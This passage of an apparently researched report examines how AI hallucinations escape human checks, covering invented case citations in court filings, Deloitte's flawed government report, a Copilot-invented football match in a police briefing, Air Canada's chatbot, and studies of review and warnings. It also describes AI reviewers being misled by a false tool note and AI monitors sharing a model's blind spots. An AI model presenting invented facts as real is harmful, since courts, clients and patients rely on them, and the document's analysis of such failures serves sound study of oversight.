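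A second AI pass is likely to miss what the first got wrong. A model can invent a citation because the name, court and number fit a familiar pattern. Another model that judges only whether the citation looks plausible will probably accept it for the same reason. The two models may also share much of their training text. Three such passes therefore provide much less assurance than three independent checks would.

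Software can still check citations independently if it looks up each case in a full database and compares the quotation with the original text. But a tool may not cover every case, and users can misread the lack of a warning. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* told another lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations and did not flag the inaccuracies". Westlaw is a commercial legal database, and many court decisions have only a Westlaw citation. He knew his tools did not verify such citations, yet treated the lack of a warning as a reason to keep the citations.

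The lawyer also said he had lacked the time to visit a law library, where he could have used Westlaw for free. Warnings did not change his behaviour. In his written explanation to the judge, he quoted an article about the *Mata* decision as if the words came from the decision itself. He then submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. The judge finally ruled against his client by default, without deciding the merits of its defence, so the client bore much of the loss from its lawyer's failure to check his work.

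### Why courts rely on the other side

Judges often learn about fake citations from the opposing lawyers. In *Flycatcher*, the first warning came from a lawyer for another defendant that had also asked the court to dismiss the claims. Two days after the brief was filed, he emailed its author a list of errors, including at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the words quoted from them. The author asked him to check the replacement brief as well, but he refused.

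This kind of checking is expensive. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer who exposed the fakes claimed $43,086.59 at $575 an hour. That is at most about 75 hours of work, including time spent on the claim itself. In October the court ordered the offending lawyer to pay $38,877.59, reasoning that courts depend on lawyers to point out an opponent's false citations. The possibility of payment gives lawyers another reason to check their opponents' citations, but they must do the work before they know whether they will be paid.

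Judges may have little time to check citations themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a judge in a busy part of Texas who wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations. In Kansas, Overstock had given the court a table of the errors, and Lexos's lawyers had asked to correct them. The judge learned of the problem only several months later, because nothing in the list of filings had alerted her.

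Sometimes a quick look at a filing is enough to suggest that AI wrote it. One in another New York case still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer had let others use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court therefore could not rely on his name on the papers as assurance that a lawyer had read them.

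Relying on opponents to catch invented citations also works badly when both sides are careless. In a 2026 Mississippi case, the judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases. She fined four lawyers a total of $8,000, barred two of them from her court for two years, and warned about local lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp" for colleagues elsewhere. An opponent without a lawyer may lack the skills or database access to check citations.

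Courts differ on how much blame a late reviewer deserves. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but fined only two of them, in the amount of $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. The local lawyer in Kansas also received the brief late, on the day it was due, but was fined.

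### When the error is in the ruling

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, also failed to verify AI output and issued rulings containing errors, according to Straight Arrow News. Opposing lawyers can challenge a brief before the judge relies on it, but they normally see a ruling only once it is official, so checking it before then is up to the judge and the judge's staff.

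An error in a ruling can also do more damage than one in a brief, because other lawyers may cite the ruling as authority. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* told Judge Failla that when he could not find a proper citation for a case, he looked for another case that cited it. She objected that this "tells you what some other court thought the case said" and is no substitute for reading the case. If a real ruling had cited an invented case, his method would have appeared to confirm that the case was real.

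## How do AI errors get through other organisations?

The opposing side in a court case has a reason to check filings, but most workplace documents have no such reader. If a consultant's report or a police briefing contains an AI error, an outsider may be the first to notice it, or it may go unnoticed. The table compares five examples using the same four questions.

| Example | Where the error came from | Who was meant to catch it | Why it got through | Who bore the loss |
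|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for an Australian government department | AI that staff used to complete citations and summarise a court case | Deloitte's reviewers | The firm did not follow its review process | Deloitte, which repaid part of its fee, and the department's reputation |
| West Midlands Police's briefing on football supporters | An intelligence manager's search with Microsoft Copilot | Intelligence staff and commanders | The result went into police plans unchecked | The force and its relations with the public |
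| Air Canada's advice on fares | A chatbot on the airline's website | The airline | Customers saw answers that no employee had checked | The customer, until a tribunal made the airline pay |
| Medical transcripts | Speech-to-text software | The clinician who signs the record | The reader may have no recording to compare | Potentially the patient |
| Code at a software company | AI coding tools | Colleagues who review changes | Code grew faster than the number of reviewers | Unknown |

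### A report with references to books that don't exist

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review whether the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. Under the framework, the government penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in it.

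The correspondence appears in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte's report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. The report also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design, but according to the journalist's list, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

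After assessing a business case, the department agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, without clearing either use with the department. The known errors came from these two tasks, which looked clerical, rather than from the technically difficult work the department had approved.

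Completing a citation is riskier than formatting one, because the model has to supply missing facts. Models tend to guess arbitrary facts such as titles and page numbers, like the birthdays in the research by Kalai and colleagues.

Deloitte had procedures that might have caught the errors. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm did not say in the letter who should have opened the sources or why they didn't. It had also broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

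That second failure made it harder for the department to judge the problem. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, complained that Deloitte's staff had blamed the errors on poor transcription and never told her department that AI was the cause. Deloitte had given the AI explanation to a different department, Finance. A transcription error suggests that a real source exists and someone copied its details badly. If a model may have invented the source, the client needs to check whether anything supports the sentence that cites it.

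Rishniw demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of the original contract price of about A$440,000. The firm corrected the citations and the case summary and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, the findings never depended on the works Deloitte had cited to support them.

### A football match that never took place

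On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters. The city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on events at sports grounds, had decided on 16 October that Maccabi's supporters should not attend, as West Midlands Police had recommended. In a written report for the group's further meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

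In a letter to MPs, the chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), explained how the match got into the report. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan, received the results by email and included the match in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented the match at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy. Five weeks later it was in the written report.

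With each step, the chatbot's claim looked more like police intelligence. Anyone could have checked it against a list of West Ham's fixtures. The force's football officer had also run a Google search on the same subject, so someone could have compared the chatbot's answer with the search results.

Some of the material in the force's report had not passed through its dedicated structure for checking intelligence, and the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. These are preliminary findings from *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter by Andy Cooke, who was then the chief inspector of constabulary.

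The force also lost track of where the claim came from. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He learned that Copilot had been used three days later, four months after the search. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. It had seen evidence suggesting that Copilot was used without authorisation and that nobody initially told him.

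### How much did the hallucination contribute to the ban?

The invented match probably mattered less than its fame suggests. The force did not mention it in its oral briefings to the safety group on 7 and 16 October, and the written report came after the decision. The police watchdog, the IOPC, says the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision", which does not fit Cooke's dates. But the group's chair said the group would use the report to consider the matter completely afresh, and Cooke assumes the inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

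Other AI output may have had more influence. The force moved towards a ban because of its assessment of disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the assessment's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. After other people challenged the proposal, the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. On 10 October, six days before the decision, the gold commander sent the chair a letter containing questionable claims, some of which the committee also attributes to an AI search. Like the Kansas lawyer who asked ChatGPT for legal authority, the force was by then gathering support for a conclusion it already preferred.

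Not all of the report's errors came from AI. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies and links only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The force wrote that 5,000 officers had policed the match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. This looks like an ordinary misunderstanding. The force also wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, the person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter.

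Cooke attributes this to confirmation bias, in which the force gave more weight to evidence for what it already believed. Readers are less likely to check a false claim that fits their expectations, whether it comes from Copilot or a misheard conversation. Without AI, there would therefore have been fewer errors, but the force would still have been less likely to check those that fit its expectations.

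The report's errors also spread beyond the safety group. One officer told inspectors that the force had taken its main media messages from the report, so the press and public heard a version of events based partly on false claims. Guildford repeated some of the inaccurate information about Amsterdam to MPs.

The ban harmed the Maccabi supporters who missed the match, though nobody can say how much of that harm AI caused. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had damaged its relations with the local Jewish community, mainly by failing to consult it. Guildford retired in January, and in August 2026 the IOPC said it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

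### A customer with little reason to check

Deloitte and the police had staff who could have checked the output before anyone outside relied on it, but Air Canada's chatbot answered customers directly. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

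In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

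The airline should have checked the chatbot against its policy, because one correction would have protected every customer who asked the same question. Moffatt could protect only himself, and only if he suspected that the airline was wrong about its own rules. Before the ruling, the airline had little financial reason to look for such errors, since each one cost the customer a few hundred dollars and most customers would not go to a tribunal over that amount.

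The Air Canada case shows who bears the loss when an organisation publishes automated answers, but it may not have involved an LLM. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

### Medical records without a recording

A doctor who was present for a conversation with a patient may sign an AI-written note without noticing that the software invented a sentence. Another doctor who reads the note a year later, without having heard the conversation, has little way to tell that sentence from the patient's own words.

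In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI. About 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about people. Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer. The tests date from 2023 and used recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, rather than recordings of medical appointments, so they don't show how often a current medical tool makes these errors.

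An organisation can make such errors impossible to check. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla's medical transcription tool, which was built on Whisper, deleted the original audio for data safety reasons. Deleting recordings reduces the risk to patients' privacy, but it leaves the doctor's memory as the only independent evidence of what the patient said.

A related experiment suggests that a doctor's signature is weak assurance that AI-written text is correct. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some containing deliberate errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts without edits. This was a simulation, and the task differed from checking a note, when the doctor has just heard what the patient said.

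### More code than reviewers could read

In each of these cases, someone could have found the error with a fairly short check. Errors are harder to find when there is more output than anyone has time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted) per engineer within twelve months.

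| Measure | Starting level | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025, but AI does not explain all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. In their main estimate, AI use was associated with output 1.46 times as high. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

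The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. At the shares in the table, people had reviewed 89 of the original 100 and now reviewed about 211 of the 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, even though people were reviewing more than twice as many as before.

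The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have run out of time for careful review rather than become lazier. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, though, because a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, and each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. If the median is a fair guide, each reviewer had about 3.5 times as much code to review. Monthly spending on one of the AI coding tools rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company bought much more capacity to write code without a similar increase in its capacity to review it.

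Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more lightly than other code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than the others. After the mandate, the AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision. The fall in review coverage therefore affected code in general, including code people wrote themselves.

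### What flat revert rates leave unseen

If less human review had let through many more serious faults, the company might have had to undo, or "revert", more of its changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about flat, falling slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out other drawbacks.

A change is reverted only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. In an invented example, 4% of merged changes contain a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, while the share of changes that leave a serious fault in the code triples from 2% to 6%. The share of faults that developers notice could plausibly fall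 if fewer people read the code.

Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. AI may have been creating more bugs, or it may have been helping developers clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records linking each fix to its cause.

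They did check whether developers tended to open a bug fix soon after one of their AI-written changes merged. Within 7 or 14 days of the merge, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses faults that another developer fixed or that appeared later. A security flaw, for example, might go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

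The merge rate is even less informative about quality. He and colleagues call it "essentially flat", but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of proposals that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. More importantly, most merges used to follow a human review, but late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. After that, the same merge rate could reflect a much weaker check.

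The study shows a large rise in the harm formula's N but does not measure the error rate, p, or the detection rate, d. The automated reviewers may have caught enough faults to make up for the missing human reviews. The company could test this by planting known faults in pull requests and counting how many each kind of review finds.

### Which causes have numbers behind them

The software company provides the only detailed measurements of how growing output affected review. They show that review thinned as output grew, but not that the output target caused it. Output changed by only about 10% at the date of the mandate, and most of the gain came as developers started using AI and then used it more. A company with the same tools and no target might have had the same queue. The target may have made the problem easier to ignore, since it counted merged pull requests regardless of how carefully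 anyone had read them.

The evidence on unapproved use comes from individual cases. Deloitte's staff used AI for tasks they had not cleared with the client, and the police search was apparently unauthorised. But errors also got through where the organisation had approved the AI. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website, and the software company encouraged its developers to use AI. The cases also can't show that unapproved use is more dangerous, because staff who use AI without permission and without visible trouble never appear in an official inquiry.

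Unapproved use of AI may cause harm by making people less willing to say where a claim came from. An employee who would have to admit to breaking a rule has a reason not to mention Copilot. Others may not know that they are using AI. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* points out that Google's search results now include AI-generated overviews and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its browser, so an employee who says "I found it on Google" may be passing on AI output. West Midlands Police paused its use of Copilot after the case, according to The Jewish Chronicle, but that would not remove AI summaries from ordinary search results.

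The evidence for unclear responsibility for checking also comes from cases, and this explanation fits some better than others. Deloitte had a review process and the police had an intelligence structure, so both organisations had assigned the checking, but people bypassed these arrangements. The explanation fits the safety group better, because its members relied on the police for information about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee criticised them for not challenging claims about events on the public record. But the group existed to gather advice from experts such as the police, and its members may reasonably have thought that verifying police intelligence was not their job.

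Newer guidance makes the person who uses the AI responsible for its output. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* tells officers and staff that they remain accountable for what Copilot generates and should always check it. This is clear for the intelligence manager who ran the search, but less helpful to a commander who receives an email without knowing that it contains Copilot output.

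No experiment described here tested what happens when someone reuses a claim without knowing that AI produced it. Labelling the claim as AI-generated might not make readers much more sceptical, since a label made little difference to the physicians in the experiment that Sánchez cites. But a label could still help readers decide what kind of check to make. Someone who sees "Copilot search" instead of "police intelligence" knows that they may have to find a source for the claim, rather than assuming that an officer has one.

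According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate said in its final report in September 2026 that revised guidance should have members of safety groups declare any use of AI. In the West Ham case, the silver commander wrote his report seven weeks after the search and could have declared only the AI use he knew about. A declaration would therefore have required someone to record the use of Copilot in the first email and keep that record with the claim through the tactical plan and the gold meeting.

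## Which changes to tools and working practice reduce the harm?

Asking people to declare their use of AI takes little effort, but nobody has shown that it prevents errors. Most of the other working practices that employers and professional bodies recommend are also unproven. Researchers have mainly tested changes to what appears on the screen, such as a warning, a confidence rating or a page of search results.

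A remedy that makes people reject wrong advice may also make them reject correct advice, and using it usually takes time. A test that measures only how many errors people caught therefore can't show whether the remedy is worth using.

### Warnings and highlighted doubts

The simplest change is to tell users that the model can be wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning made people better at telling hallucinations from true answers, without making them doubt the true ones. But even with the warning, they detected only 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones.

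Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two more elaborate designs. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence highlighted. The last group saw an argument for one answer but had to work out which one.

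| Advice on the logic questions | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 63% |

The first column is RAIR. The second is close to RSR but also counts people who resisted wrong advice and kept their own wrong answer.

Only the reminder improved both figures. People who saw it followed right advice about 1.6 times as often as wrong advice, compared with about 1.2 times for those who saw plain advice. The evidence is thin, because this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and there was no clear improvement on the bean task. The researchers had also asked participants not to look anything up, so the reminder to verify can only have made them think again. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade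 for people who see the same sentence under every answer.

Highlighting raised resistance to wrong advice by 18 percentage points and lowered the use of right advice by 14, although the second change could be due to chance. If both effects are real, whether highlighting helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI 100 times and the AI is wrong in ten of those cases. Highlighting would stop the person from accepting about two wrong answers but lead them to reject about 13 right ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

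Part of the problem may be that the highlighting measures how uncertain the model was about its choice of words, not whether the facts are right. A model summarising a contract might give "ends" and "expires" similar probabilities but give the wrong number of days a high probability. The software would then highlight a harmless word and leave the error unmarked.

Highlighting also made people spend longer on the advice. Leaving out the answer made them spend even longer, nearly doubling the relative time spent on advice in the bean task. None of the three designs made people's final answers measurably more accurate.

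### A confidence rating from other models

A rating for the whole answer may be easier to use than highlighted words. Qazi and colleagues tested such a rating in their 2026 nudge trial, in which 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

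That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the group's earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The score also covers all six cases, so on its own it doesn't show whether the nudge helped physicians reject the errors or encouraged them to trust the sound advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both.

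The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. When ChatGPT produces a hallucination by itself, similar models may also rate it as plausible. If all three models rate it highly, it gets a green light. Physicians might then be more likely to accept it than if they had seen no rating, much as physicians using CORA often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

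A more radical proposal is to hide the AI's advice unless someone needs it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which AI assistance did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists because they gave its advice too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar suggests letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. This would save clinicians a lot of reading, but none of them would check a scan that the AI had confidently misread.

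### Search results beside the answer

Search results give readers evidence from outside the model. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 US adults to rate the accuracy of nine chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results for the same question, and others had to run a search themselves.

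| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones, which makes search a better option than highlighting. The gap in ratings between true answers and minor hallucinations roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when people were shown search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. But even after searching, people rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale.

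The results depend on the quality of the search. About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, and a rate that high is unlikely for questions about private contracts or obscure points of law. The experiment required people in the last group to search, so it shows how much searching helps but not how many people would choose to do it. When Ding and colleagues left the choice to users, the users rarely checked.

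A tool can encourage checks by making them easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Explanations that do not reduce the effort of checking may do little. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm. For the contract summary, this suggests linking directly to the cancellation clause, since a reader sent to a 60-page file would still have to find the clause.

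Developers have a commercial reason to hesitate before adding search to their models. Participants who saw search results or ran a search thought less of the model than those who saw only its answers, apparently because they noticed more of its errors.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Tools can require users to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, which gives them something to compare it with. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it and others had to click to get it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did. People who enjoy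 effortful thinking benefited most. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective designs also tended to be the most frustrating.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Yao and colleagues tested steps such as reading first, to counter LLM hallucinations, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites their work as evidence that forcing may even make automation bias worse. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, every participant answered alone first, but those who then saw plain advice still followed wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it doesn't show whether answering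 first helped.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a customised version of GPT-4. Of 70 US physicians, 27 saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first diagnosed each case with conventional resources and pasted their answers into the chat. GPT-4 then gave its analysis and compared it with theirs, and they could revise their answers.

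Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. Those using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

The trial was not designed to test protection from wrong advice, so this result is weaker evidence against answering first than it seems. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so physicians generally gained by agreeing with it. A design that encouraged agreement would score well in such a trial even if it made physicians more likely to accept an error. When the AI went second, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so its advice sometimes made decisions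 worse.

The 75% also came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

The AI's second opinion was also weaker when the physician answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, but 3% of the time when it answered first. The researchers had told GPT-4 to disregard the physician's answer, but that answer still influenced it at times. Software could fix this by storing the physician's answer and withholding it until the model has finished its own analysis.

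The extra time was modest. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second, but the difference could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the average with the AI second rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first.

### From better answers to less harm

All these experiments score answers, and a better answer does not always prevent a loss. A trial of an AI support tool in Kenyan primary care measured patient outcomes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, the trial covered 16 clinics and more than 9,600 patients, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients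 with the tool and 2.0% without it.

A remedy for hallucination could produce the same pattern, although this tool was not specifically one. Many patients recover whatever the clinician writes, so a better decision often makes no difference within two weeks. Because failures were so rare, even a trial this large could also miss a small benefit.

### Working practices that still need a test

No study described here includes a randomised test of any practice in the next table. The case for these practices comes from documented failures and arithmetic.

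| Practice | Failure it is meant to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named checker | Each reviewer assumes that another has checked | One person's time, and dependence on that person |
| A record of sources opened | Nobody can tell where a claim came from or whether anyone checked it | Minutes for each claim |
| Checks matched to stakes | Reviewers spend scarce time on harmless errors | Some small errors get through |
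| Automatic citation checks | Invented cases and quotations look real | Software, and false reassurance about what it doesn't cover |
| Limits on volume | Output grows faster than review | Output forgone |

Naming one person to check citations makes most sense when reviewers are relying on one another. In the earlier example, 30% of fake citations got through when two of three reviewers left the work to the third. A named checker with enough time to catch 95% would let through 5%. Three independent checks would let through only 2.7%, so an organisation that can afford three reviewers might give each a separate job, such as confirming that the case exists, comparing the quotation with the original and judging whether the case supports the argument.

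The named checker could show that the work was done by recording, for each claim, the source, who opened it and the sentence that supports the claim. That sentence is better evidence of a check than a ticked box marked "verified", because finding it usually means opening the source. At three minutes each, checking 60 citations would take three hours. A manager who can see which checks were done can also reward checking directly, without the very large bonuses that Bastani and Cachon's argument implies are needed when checks are invisible.

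Checking high-stakes work more closely makes better use of limited time, as the example of the 50 memos showed. But if nobody ever opens the low-stakes memos, the firm won't notice when their error rate rises. Checking a few at random would solve this and take little time.

Software can automate some of these checks. A complete legal database could in principle expose invented cases and false quotations, which made up nearly three-quarters of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis of court filings. Most of the rest were misdescriptions of real cases, and finding those requires a person or another model to judge what the case means.

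A model doing that job can also rely too heavily on its tools. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested LLMs on finding security flaws in code, using notes from an analysis tool. Inserting a false note that a missing safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models checked the code for the supposed problem.

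Instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when it checked each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. The gain for another model was about half as large and could have been chance. If the same happens with legal documents, an AI reviewer should see each citation and its source, but not a colleague's note saying that everything has been checked.

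Limiting volume is the most direct remedy when people run out of time to review, and probably the least popular. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people were reviewing about 211 of every 310 pull requests by the end. To restore the earlier review rate of 89% without more reviewers, the company would have had to accept only about 237 of every 310, which would have kept about two-thirds of the growth in output. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many faults the missing reviews would have caught, which the company didn't measure.

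### Do professional duties and court sanctions deter people?

Professional rules already require lawyers to check what they file. The American Bar Association advised in a 2024 formal opinion that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London said that guidance alone was not enough and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply.

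A sanction encourages lawyers to check citations only to the extent that they expect a court to notice fake ones. Suppose 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fake citation, courts notice half of those, and a proper check takes a lawyer three hours at $300 an hour. The expected penalty from a $5,000 fine is then $125 per unchecked brief, well below the $900 cost of checking. Adding an order to pay the other side $38,877.59, as in the case that Greenberg Traurig described, raises the expected penalty to about $1,100. Public embarrassment and lost clients may matter more than either the fine or the order.

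There is no good evidence on how well sanctions deter people from filing fake citations. Charlotin's count of new cases fell during 2026, but he mostly credited better AI. His database also leaves out people who checked their citations because they feared a sanction. Some lawyers were plainly not deterred, such as the one in *Flycatcher* who filed another fake citation while already in trouble for the first set. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing courts that introduced heavy penalties at different times. They could check a random sample of filings from each court, because stricter judges might catch more of the fakes.

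### The European Union's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

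These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

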